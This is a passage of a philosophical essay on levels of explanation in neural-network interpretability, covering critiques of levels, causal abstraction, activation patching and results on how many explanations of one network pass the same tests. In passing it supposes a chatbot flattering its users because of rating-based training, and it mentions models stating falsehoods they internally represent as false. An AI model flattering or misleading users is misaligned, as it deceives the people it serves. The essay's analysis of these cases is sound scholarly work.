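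A model's internals can also provide evidence about what it is able to do. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which researchers recorded a small model's activations while it processed true and false statements. A simple classifier could distinguish the true statements from the false ones with 94% accuracy using the activations from one layer. This implies that when such a model states something false, the cause is not always a lack of information. Researchers might never have reached that conclusion from the model's outputs alone.

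### The case for working from the top down

Some critics of mechanistic research think it starts at the wrong level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large models to the weather. A storm depends on large-scale patterns, so meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are also complex systems, with vast numbers of parts that each have a small effect, and that researchers should begin with high-level properties.

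They also doubt that anyone could explain a model briefly enough for people to understand. An advanced model's weights can take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short summary also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because an explanation of one behaviour does not have to summarise the whole model. Researchers described the 50,000 parameters of InceptionV1's curve-detecting circuit in a few sentences. Every short description also leaves out unusual cases, and a high-level one such as "the model is honest" leaves out far more than an account of a circuit does.

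Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger argument, based on the results of mechanistic research up to 2025. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task. Those parts explained the model's performance less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. DeepMind later gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking activations down into features, after the method did worse than a simple alternative in a test of spotting harmful requests.

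Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept, such as honesty. Researchers might record a model's activations while it follows instructions to be honest and again while it follows instructions to lie, then look for the pattern that differs. They can then strengthen or weaken that pattern and see whether the model's answers change.

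This is research on internals, and Ku and colleagues list it under implementation, next to activation patching. Even the evidence that Hendrycks and Hiscott give for studying overall organisation comes partly from experiments on internals, in which researchers removed entire layers from models and found that much of their behaviour survived. "High-level" therefore does not mean "behavioural". A table of a model's output probabilities to six decimal places is behavioural and extremely detailed, while "the model has a pattern for honesty" is a claim about internals that leaves out almost everything.

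A mechanism can have parts of any size, so the criticism is also wrong to assume that mechanistic research deals only with the smallest ones, though some of it begins there. Keller and Eisenmann describe how researchers traced the features that a model used to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. One group of features, each spread across many neurons, represented Texas, and together with others it led to the answer "Austin". Keller and Eisenmann add that the method works for only some prompts, because many features still have no clear meaning.

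### How findings at one level constrain another

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) reject the choice between top-down and bottom-up approaches. They think neuroscientists' attempts to explain the brain by mapping all its connections promised too much, partly because even researchers who claim to start without a theory must choose which parts to record and which behaviour to test. They point out that scientists have fully mapped a tiny worm's neurons and connections, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

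Studying behaviour alone risks misjudging what a model has learned. If most of the animals in a model's training photographs stood on grass, for example, it may sort photographs of animals from photographs of objects by detecting grass, without having an abstract concept of an animal. Vilas and colleagues therefore distinguish a behaviour from the capacity behind it. On their account, the computational level describes the capacity, so a list of right answers is only evidence for a description at that level.

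They show how the levels fit together with the example of recalling facts. A fact has a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. The capacity is to supply the attribute when given the other two. One possible algorithm works like this:

1. Raise the scores of words associated with the subject. "France" raises "Paris", "wine" and "French".
2. Raise the scores of words associated with the relation. "Capital" raises "Paris", "London" and "Rome".
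3. Add the scores together and choose the highest. "Paris" wins because it gained from both.

To carry out these steps, a network must detect "France" and supply words that go with it. Researchers have found that certain layers of language models can work as a memory that does this, with one set of weights detecting a pattern and another supplying the associated information.

Each level limits what can be true at the others. A network's architecture makes some functions impossible for it to compute, so any computational description that includes one of them must be wrong. An account of the steps a system follows also helps researchers know what to look for in its parts. Scientists had long known which brain areas were involved in understanding speech, but they understood each area's role much better once they had a theory of the steps. Without such an account, a part's role is easy to mistake.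 For example, researchers had located facts in the middle layers of a GPT model, but finding where a fact was stored did not reliably show where to edit it.

Behaviour provides a further check on an account of how models recall facts. A model may fail to name a capital because the fact was missing from its training data, or because the wording of the question did not elicit it. Vilas and colleagues expect these failures to have different mechanisms, so a good account of recall should distinguish them. For example, if the three steps above are right, making the subject clearer should help when the wording is at fault but not when the model never learned the fact.

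Higher-level explanations can stand on their own despite such constraints, because Woodward's test concerns whether more detail would improve an explanation, not how researchers found it. Researchers may need to examine many layers to learn that a model combines two sets of associations, but they can still leave the layers out when they explain why it answered "Paris".

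## The view that talk of levels misleads

Kim thought that talk of levels might turn out to be only "a harmless but suggestive metaphor" (quoted in List). Several philosophers of science agree that it is a metaphor but think it is harmful, because it leads people to expect a single ordering of things where there are several, and to look for explanations in the wrong places.

### Parts that do not line up

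Biology textbooks often present the living world as a series of levels, in which molecules make up cells, cells make up tissues, and so on through organs, organisms and populations to ecosystems. In *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, Potochnik and McGill (2012) accept that wholes have parts but deny that this sorts the world into levels. If it did, everything on one level would consist only of things from the next level down, and everything on a level would have the same kinds of parts. Ecosystems don't meet the first condition, because they contain single molecules of food waste as well as populations. Organisms don't meet the second, because people have organs while an amoeba is a single cell.

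Supervenience does not restore the ordering of levels, because the facts that together determine something need not all belong to one level. For example, whether a fish that looks like a fallen leaf is camouflaged on a stream bed depends on its shape and pigment cells, the leaves around it, and whether its predators hunt by sight in daylight. Only some of these are facts about the fish's parts. Similarly, whether a model deletes a file depends on the machine's permissions as well as the model's internals.

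Miller replies that levels can be untidy and still be real. A computer's folders have levels, even though a folder can hold loose files next to other folders, and a file remains the same file when someone moves it to another level. This fairly answers the complaint about irregular parts. But Miller is willing to treat much of what biologists say about levels as metaphor, especially where they add finer levels such as tissues.

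Language models are more uniformly organised than organisms. In a typical model, every layer contains the same number of attention heads, and every head belongs to a layer. If levels required only uniform parts, the model's architecture would have them. But engineers chose that architecture, and what a model learns in training need not follow its divisions.

Potochnik and McGill suggest replacing levels with scale, meaning the area or length of time that an observation covers. In one study of two bird species, areas ten metres across with more of one species had fewer of the other, because the birds competed for nesting sites. At ten kilometres across, areas with more of one species also had more of the other, because both preferred coniferous forest. The scale affected both the pattern and its explanation.

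Scale is continuous, so researchers must decide where to draw boundaries, and the best place depends on the question. A squirrel and an oak are both organisms, but the oak is about a hundred times taller. That difference matters for explaining why oaks evolved to produce acorns in occasional large bursts, because one squirrel eats too few acorns to affect the tree's evolution. The relevant comparison is between a tree and a whole population of squirrels. The difference in size hardly matters for studying how fast each species moves north as the climate warms.

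Scale works less well outside ecology. Robertson and Wilson point out that Newtonian physics does not correspond to any particular scale, since its laws cover balls rolling down ramps as well as planets in orbit. In a neural network, it is unclear what to measure. We could count neurons, weights or tokens, and each would order things differently.

### Replacing levels with plainer ideas

Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, identifies four purposes for which philosophers wanted levels: to understand reduction, to describe how nature is organised, to make sense of how scientists talk, and to analyse causation between wholes and parts. Eronen argues that composition and scale serve all four. In the retina, for example, a light-sensitive cell affects the firing of a neighbouring cell and also releases molecules of glutamate. Philosophers might say that the glutamate is on a lower level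 than the neighbouring cell, but we can just say that the molecules are much smaller. Composition can't express this difference, because the glutamate isn't part of that cell.

Eronen mainly criticises Craver and Bechtel's account of levels in mechanisms. In Craver's version at the time, two things were on the same level if they were components of the same mechanism and neither was a component of the other. Eronen argues that this test fails however we understand "component". Rods and cones, the retina's two kinds of light-sensitive cell, contain the same kind of sodium channel. If parts of parts count as components, a rod and a channel inside it are both on the same level as a cone, although the channel is part of the rod. If only direct components count, a channel in a rod and a channel in a cone can never be on the same level, because they belong directly to different cells. Craver has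 since decided that no such test is needed. Eronen replies that if things can be on different levels but never on the same one, we are no longer talking about levels.

Eronen also searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* and found the phrase "cellular level" in fewer than 3.5% of about 16,500 articles. This is weak evidence, because scientists can think in terms of levels without using that phrase. Eronen accepts the word "level" when it means either composition or scale.

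Amie Thomasson's *It's a Jumble Out There* (2014) puts the burden of proof on people who believe in levels. As Miller reports the argument, they must examine the world to show how each level differs from the next and what holds it together. Miller tries this with life and finds it difficult, because no one ability marks out a level of living things. Living things keep their internal conditions stable, reproduce and use energy, but these abilities do not always occur together. Red blood cells keep their internal conditions fairly stable but have no genes, while mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have genes of their own but a weaker membrane.

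In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* (2021), Potochnik compares several relations used to define levels, including composition, size, speed, realisation and abstraction. These often put things in different orders. The metal in the soldered joints of an old water system may deform very slowly until many joints give way and the whole system suddenly fails. The system's failure is at a higher level than the change in any one joint if larger things are higher, but at a lower level if slower changes are higher.

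Potochnik argues that using just one of these relations doesn't solve the problem, because it usually produces nests rather than levels. Nests are like sets of Russian dolls. Each set is ordered from the inside out, but nothing determines which doll in one set matches which doll in another.

### Explanations that are not stacked

Fodor used levels to defend the special sciences against reduction. Potochnik, in *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels* (2024), also opposes reduction but thinks that levels are now unhelpful. Fodor compared an economic explanation of payments in shell beads with an imagined physical one, but no scientists study the physics of such payments. When scientists offer several explanations of the same thing, they usually describe different causes. To explain a tendency towards aggression, for example, neuroscientists look at brain structures, geneticists at genes, and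 sociologists at social surroundings. Genes influence brain structures but are not components of them, and social surroundings are a separate influence.

Such explanations can't be ranked by how general they are, either. One explanation of the scarlet ibis's bright red colour is that the bird can process certain pigments, which also helps to explain the colours of many other birds. Another is that the colour may attract mates, which connects it with other showy features that evolved in the same way. Each explanation is general in a different respect, and both may be true.

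Potochnik uses "localism" for the assumption that we can explain something by its own features, its immediate causes and perhaps its parts. If localism were true, the only choice would be how finely to describe these things. This assumption might mislead people about AI. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users. Its developers may have trained it on ratings from people who liked flattery, the company that runs it may have instructed it to be encouraging, and a feature in its activations may be unusually strong. The ratings and instructions are further causes, not coarser descriptions of the feature, and someone who looked only inside the model could miss them.

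The criticism has less force against the contrast between behaviour and mechanism. The statement "the network adds correctly" and an account of how it combines two numbers describe the same process, and researchers produce both. Such pairs may be rare in other sciences, but they are common in research on neural networks.

In *How to define levels of explanation*, Clarke (2017) examines a standard argument that higher-level explanations are irreplaceable because they leave out lower-level details. Clarke shows that this is a family of arguments, because "lower" can mean several things. Clarke proposes four precise definitions, and the argument is much more promising under some than under others. We therefore can't judge the argument until we know which definition its author has in mind.

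### What the defenders can keep

Craver thinks people are about as likely to give up the metaphor of levels as to give up metaphors of weight. The word has many legitimate uses, and we have to judge each one separately. For example, whether causes can cross levels depends on the kind of level. If levels are sizes, causes often cross them, as when a louse attaches itself to a whale. If one level realises the other, it makes little sense to say that one causes the other. The movement of the molecules in hot soup doesn't cause the heat, because the heat consists in that movement. An old cookbook apparently got this wrong when it explained that microwaves make the molecules rub together, and that the friction heats the soup.

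This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the metaphor is always a mistake, but people can still confuse its different meanings. Potochnik notes that in 2007 Craver and Bechtel treated levels of mechanisms as a kind of part-whole level, though they later distinguished the two. Writers can avoid the confusion by saying which relation they mean, but then the word "level" adds little.

Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, defends levels as real features of the world, but only where parts fit neatly into wholes. More complex systems also have what Wimsatt calls *perspectives*, such as the anatomy, physiology and genetics of an organism. Each divides the organism in its own way and is enough on its own to solve some problems but not others. None is higher than another, because each spans several levels. Wimsatt thinks it makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features consist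 of physiological processes or the reverse.

In the most tangled systems, so many problems require several perspectives at once that the boundaries between perspectives break down too. Wimsatt calls these systems *causal thickets*, and thinks they include most of neurophysiology, psychology and social life. People who study a thicket can expect to disagree about how to divide it, and even about whether they can.

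Potochnik and McGill's counterexamples do little to weaken Wimsatt's view, because he never claimed that levels were universal. But Potochnik doubts that looking for levels is useful if exceptions are so common. Researchers can study parts and wholes without sorting them into levels. Looking for levels may also lead them to overlook influences from outside a system, which they might notice sooner if they started by thinking of a network of causes.

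List requires only a partial order, so some levels may not be ranked relative to each other. This answers the objection that there is no single ladder. List accepts that some people may therefore prefer to speak of "scales" or "domains", but keeps the word "levels" because it is so common. Potochnik also objects that we learn very little from a partial order if most explanations can't be ranked relative to each other. This problem is more serious the fewer explanations we can rank in a given case.

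### Which way is up in a network

People describe language models in terms of layers, attention heads, features and personas (the characters that a chatbot presents, such as a patient tutor). Which of these is at a higher level depends on what "higher" means.

If wholes are higher than their parts, a layer is higher than its attention heads. A feature is harder to place because it is a pattern across many neurons that also take part in many other patterns, so a layer does not divide into features as neatly as it divides into heads. A persona, such as a patient tutor, has no clear place in this order because the network's layers are not parts of the persona, just as the parts of a projector are not parts of a character in a film.

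"Higher" can also mean later in the order of processing. Craver gives the example of vision, where information passes from lower-level processing in the retina to higher-level processing in the brain. People often call the later layers of a neural network its higher layers in the same sense. An attention head in layer 20 is then higher than layer 3, even though heads are parts of layers. A persona has no position in this order, because it appears over a whole conversation, and the model runs through all its layers for every token it writes.

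Ordering descriptions by grain can place a part above the whole that contains it. One description is coarser than another if the finer one determines everything in the coarser one, but not the other way round. A complete record of a layer's activity determines what each of its heads is doing, but a record of one head does not determine what the rest of the layer is doing. The description of the head is therefore coarser. If a coarser description counts as higher, as List proposes for levels of description, the description of the head is also higher than the description of the layer that contains it.

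Often, neither of two descriptions is coarser than the other. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that a feature's strength is the sum of their activations. Activations of 3 and 1 give a strength of 4, but so do 2 and 2, so the strength does not determine the first neuron's activation. Activations of 3 and 4 give a strength of 7, so the first neuron's activation does not determine the strength either. Both quantities are coarser than the full pair of activations, but neither is coarser than the other.

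A persona is a coarser description than a complete record of a model and its conversation, because many different models could present the same persona, such as a patient tutor. But a persona is usually neither coarser nor finer than a single feature, since either can change while the other stays the same.

Abstraction, meaning how much detail we leave out, is a property of descriptions, as Potochnik stresses, and we can describe anything more or less abstractly. We might say that an attention head finds the last mention of a name, or we might list its thousands of weights. We might call a persona "patient", or write a hundred pages on how it would answer different students. The short description of the head is more abstract than the long description of the persona, so abstraction does not rank heads and personas themselves.

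These orderings are all legitimate, but a conclusion about one does not carry over to another. For example, if a persona is "higher" than a feature because it is a more general fact about the model, it does not follow that the feature is part of the persona or comes before it.

### Where to divide a network

A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder chooses how many features it will extract. In a larger set, several finer features often replace a single coarse one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In the Anthropic study that Rabiza discusses, a set of 512 features included one for base64, a code that represents computer data mainly as letters and digits. A set of about 4,000 features from the same network had three for base64: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text.

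The method does not guarantee that finer features will subdivide coarser ones the way counties subdivide a country. If they always did, both descriptions could be right, but a different setting might produce features that each contain parts of several earlier ones.

Williams and colleagues think different purposes call for different decompositions, in which case a network need not have one true decomposition. Biology has precedents for this view. Craver mentions Camillo Golgi, who stained brain cells to study their structure, and Alan Hodgkin, who studied electrical signals in the nerve fibres of squid. If asked for the important parts of a cell, Golgi would have described its visible structures and Hodgkin its membrane and the currents through it, and both would have been right.

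Other researchers hope to find natural parts of networks that do not depend on the researcher's choices. Sharkey and colleagues list how to decompose networks among the field's open problems. This matters in practice because someone who checks a model for a dangerous feature needs to know whether the feature would still appear if they had used a different setting.

Wimsatt calls something *robust* if we can detect it in several independent ways. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But methods may be less independent than they look. Wimsatt notes that designers of new IQ tests chose questions partly because the results agreed with older tests, so the agreement between old and new tests was weaker evidence than it seemed. Similarly, two sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on the same activations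 are not independent.

Cell biologists once faced a similar problem with mesosomes, small structures they saw in bacteria after preparing the samples in several ways. They thought they had found a new part of the cell, but the size and number of mesosomes varied with the preparation in ways that made little sense for a real part. Biologists now widely believe that the preparation produced them.

The number of features found in a network also varies with the researcher's settings, so it is probably not a fact about the network. A particular feature may still be real, and the case for the base64 feature would be stronger if researchers could also find it by a quite different method. But more than one decomposition might be robust, and formal work suggests that several explanations of a network can pass the same tests.

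### Behaviour and mechanism without levels

People who give up talk of levels can still say most of what others mean when they call behaviour "higher" than mechanism. The phrase can stand for at least four claims:

- Behaviour is coarser than the internals. This is true only in a fixed setting.
- Behaviour comes later than the internal activity. This is true of each output and the activations that produce it.
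- Behaviour is a whole, and the activity of the circuits is part of it. This is true if "behaviour" means the whole process of answering, but not if it means only the printed answer.
- Behavioural descriptions leave out more detail. This is often false, as a long table of output probabilities shows.

Woodward's test for whether further detail matters once a variable is fixed doesn't depend on levels either, so calling that variable "higher-level" adds nothing to the test.

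Instead of talking about levels, a sceptic can specify the question, the variables used to answer it, and how much detail to describe them in. A sceptic might do this as follows for the customer-service model that declines requests in foreign languages.

| Question | Variable | How finely to describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model decline this request in everyday use? | The language of the request | English or foreign |
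| Why did it answer a French request after a researcher changed its activations? | The model's internal classification of the request | English or foreign |
| Why did its refusal begin with "Sorry"? | Other activations | Finely enough to distinguish one opening word from another |

The first explanation is behavioural and the second is mechanistic, but they are equally coarse. The second and third are both mechanistic but give different amounts of detail. Whether to describe the model's internals and how much detail to give are therefore separate choices, and calling explanations "higher" or "lower" tends to conflate them.

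Even without levels, some explanations are better than others, since the language of a request to the customer-service model still cannot explain the model's choice of opening word. Behavioural and mechanistic research also remain relevant to each other. Wimsatt agrees with the philosopher Ron McClamrock that Marr's three levels are better understood as levels of analysis, or as something like perspectives, than as levels of parts and wholes. If behaviour and mechanism are perspectives too, each is enough to solve some problems, but others need both. For example, to find out whether the model responds to the language of a request or only to certain common foreign words, researchers could test it on unusual requests and then change its activations to see which differences it uses.

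## When a high-level description is true of a network's internals

The statement "this network compares the first two objects, then the next two" may describe steps the network takes, or it may only be a convenient summary of the network's answers. The theory of *causal abstraction* offers a way to tell the difference. If the statement is true of the internals, changing the network's activations should have the effects the statement implies.

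### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value based on the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the same relation holds in both. The answer is "yes" for a pair of stars and a pair of circles, because both pairs match, and also for a star with a circle and a square with a triangle, because neither pair matches. The answer is "no" for a pair of stars and a square with a triangle, because only one pair matches. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not managed it.

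One obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the results. Written as a causal model, this is a circuit with seven variables, each of which is 0 or 1:

- A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are the four objects.
- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0.

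The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. If we set B₂ to 1 and leave the input unchanged, C changes to 1, and the circuit's output is what it would be if the second pair matched.

### When two causal models match

Let L be a detailed causal model, such as a network with one variable for each neuron, and let H be a simpler one, such as the circuit. To compare them, we need two maps. The map τ takes a complete state of L to a complete state of H. The map ω takes an intervention on L to an intervention on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every low-level intervention *i* that ω covers,

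τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here Run(Lᵢ) is the state that L ends up in after the intervention. Intervening on the detailed model L and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model H with it. The maps can leave out some low-level states and interventions, but every state of H and every intervention considered on H must correspond to something in L.

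List's mapping σ also takes lower-level states to higher-level ones, but it only specifies which facts correspond. With the map ω, the translation must still work when someone intervenes on the system.

In a *constructive abstraction*, each variable X in H has its own group Π_X of variables in L. The groups do not overlap, and some variables in L may belong to no group. A map π_X turns the values of the variables in Π_X into a value of X. Applying these maps group by group gives τ. The maps also give ω, since fixing the variables in a group amounts to fixing X at the corresponding value. H is a constructive abstraction of L if these τ and ω form an exact transformation.

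### A network with thirteen variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard set the weights of a small network by hand so that the circuit would be a constructive abstraction of it. The network has four inputs, X₁ to X₄, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output, Y. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If we call the neurons in the first hidden layer H₁ to H₄ and those in the second K₁ to K₄, the rules are:

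- H₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂) and H₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)
- H₃ = ReLU(X₃ − X₄) and H₄ = ReLU(X₄ − X₃)
- K₁ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄) and K₂ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂)
- K₃ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂) and K₄ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄)
- Y = ReLU(K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄)

The published weights omit the minus signs before 0.99, which the example needs to work. The thirteen variables correspond to the circuit as follows.

| Variable in the circuit | Variables in the network | Map |
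|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄, one each | The same value |
| B₁ | H₁ and H₂ | 1 if they are equal, 0 if not |
| B₂ | H₃ and H₄ | 1 if they are equal, 0 if not |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is 0, and 0 if Y is positive |
| None | K₁, K₂, K₃, K₄ | Ignored |

To test the match, we can use an *interchange intervention*, another name for activation patching. We patch activations from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input, and do the same with the corresponding variable in the circuit. Here we replace H₁ and H₂ in the network and B₁ in the circuit.

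| | Base run | Source run | Base run with values from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| H₁ to H₄ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | **1, 0**, 1, 0 |
| K₁ to K₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | No | No | Yes |
| B₁ and B₂ in the circuit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | **0**, 0 |
| Circuit's answer | No | No | Yes |

With B₁ set to 0, the circuit treats both pairs as unmatched and outputs "yes". The network's answer to the base input changes from "no" to "yes", as predicted.

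One success proves little, but we can check every case in this network. For any input of 0s and 1s, H₁ + H₂ is either 0 or 1, and so is H₃ + H₄. Y is 0 when the two sums are equal and 0.01 when they differ. The network and the circuit therefore agree after every interchange intervention on these groups.

Other descriptions of the same neurons fail the test. Suppose we say that H₁ and H₂ together record only whether X₁ is greater than X₂. This variable has the same value on the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), because X₁ is not greater than X₂ in either case. But copying the values of H₁ and H₂ from the second run into the first changes the network's answer from "yes" to "no". The variable supervenes on the activations but omits a difference that affects the answer, so it lacks what Woodward calls conditional irrelevance.

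Even the successful abstraction does not cover every state of the network. No input makes H₁ and H₂ both equal to 1. If we force them to that value on the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the first pair counts as matching under the map, so the circuit outputs "yes", but Y is 0.02 and the network outputs "no". The map therefore has to leave this state out. The circuit is true of the network because the two match over a stated range of interventions, here those that use values the network produces on its own inputs.

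### Many true descriptions of one network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proves that we can break down any grouping of this kind into three steps: ignoring some variables, merging others, and merging values. In the example, we ignore K₁ to K₄, merge H₁ and H₂ into one variable, and merge its values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different".

We can stop earlier and still have a true description. If we keep (1, 0) and (0, 1) apart, we get a variable that records whether the first input is greater than, less than or equal to the second. We can also go further by ignoring B₂ and letting C depend on B₁, A₃ and A₄, or by ignoring B₁ instead. Neither of these last two descriptions is an abstraction of the other, so the true descriptions of even this tiny network form a partial order, as List's levels do.

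If we ignore both B₁ and B₂, C depends directly on the four inputs. This is a behavioural description. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat behavioural evaluation as the case where the high-level model has only an input variable and an output variable. The usual measure of success, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. When the base and the source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy.

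So a behavioural description is at one end of a series of causal descriptions, and we reach mechanistic descriptions by adding variables between input and output. This supports the view that the two differ in how much they include rather than in the kind of fact they describe. But the series still has a break, because an intervention inside the network can contradict a description only if that description includes an intermediate variable, such as B₁.

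### Variables spread across neurons

Trained networks are seldom as tidy as the handmade one. Suppose a network tracks two quantities, *p* and *q*, but one neuron stores *p* + *q* and another stores *p* − *q*. If *p* and *q* are both 1, the activations are 2 and 0. To change *p* to 0 and leave *q* alone, we have to change both activations, to 1 and −1, because no group of neurons stores *p* alone.

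The solution is to convert the activations into new variables before grouping them. We compute *p* and *q* from the two neurons, replace *p*, and convert the result back into activations. Geiger and several co-authors trained a network on the task with two pairs and found no group of neurons that matched B₁ or B₂. But the circuit did match after they rotated the space of activations, which is a simple linear change of variables.

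Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, provided the translation comes from a suitable class. Much of the later dispute is about which classes are suitable.

High-level algorithms rarely match the internals of large models perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic research on these models as aiming for *approximate* causal abstraction. Researchers must then choose between a simple algorithm that the network sometimes departs from and a complicated one that fits it exactly. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit better, but it would describe the error as normal operation. With the simple algorithm, we can explain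 the wrong answer by saying that the network misrepresents the objects as the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard think such an explanation may be better even though it is less accurate.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful only if its steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They argue that a network has one ideal explanation of this kind, which researchers can try to find.

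If so, current tests may be unable to identify it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search very widely for alternative explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it might check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

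They searched in two directions:

- Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that still gave every right answer with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations such as AND and OR. On average, 535.8 sets of labels fitted each circuit.
- Starting from the algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for groups of neurons that matched their variables under every interchange intervention. They found 159 alignments with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

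One neuron can have several labels. Suppose its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on".

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

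The counts may overstate how much some of these explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they serve the same purpose and simplify in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where they locate it. By that definition, "this neuron computes OR" and "this neuron computes AND" conflict, although both can be correct readings of one activation. Also, a circuit that works on its own may not be the one the whole network relies on. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, because they passed the interchange interventions that were supposed to separate true accounts from convenient ones.

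### Any algorithm in any network

The problem becomes much worse if we place no limit on translations. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the task with two pairs, in which D₁ checks the first pair and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. C copies D₂, and D₁ affects nothing. This circuit does not seem to compare two results. But we can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. B₂ is then 1 exactly when the second pair matches, and the first circuit is an exact transformation of the second.

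To imitate setting B₁ to 0, we have to rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair and gives 1 exactly when that pair does not match. This intervention adds the comparison that the second circuit was missing.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. With no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, provided that:

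- it is possible to list all the inputs, even if the list never ends;
- the activations in every layer still determine what the input was;
- in every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the second condition allows a complicated enough translation to calculate any variable of any algorithm from the activations. The third allows it to turn an altered variable back into activations that produce the output the algorithm would give with that change.

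Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily researchers could find such translations in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm they tested first works out the order of the names and then chooses one. With a flexible non-linear translation, the algorithm matched models with random weights in 100% of interchange interventions. Those models were untrained, so the translation must have supplied the solution.

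In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, a non-linear translation gave a near-perfect match in every layer. A linear translation gave a worse match in the third layer than in earlier ones, so the separate comparisons might seem easiest to find early on, but only when the translation is linear.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem earlier, arguing that if "implements" is defined loosely enough, claims that a physical system implements a program become trivial. Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the new theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it also applies to causal accounts.

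If every algorithm for a task is true of every suitable network that performs the task, then the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm is mechanistic in form but adds no information about the network beyond its behaviour.

### Which translations to allow

The most common remedy is to allow only linear translations. One reason is that each layer multiplies activations by weights and adds up the results, so it can easily use information that is stored linearly. The results from the 410-million-parameter model also fit this idea. The model began to learn the task only about 3,000 steps into training, and the score for linear translations rose along with its performance, whereas the most flexible translation scored almost perfectly throughout.

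But a linear search can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activity rather than in its direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly, though that may partly reflect where researchers have looked. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear translation may compute part of the answer itself. Nor does restricting the search to linear translations leave a single explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 alignments using groups of ordinary neurons, without any translation.

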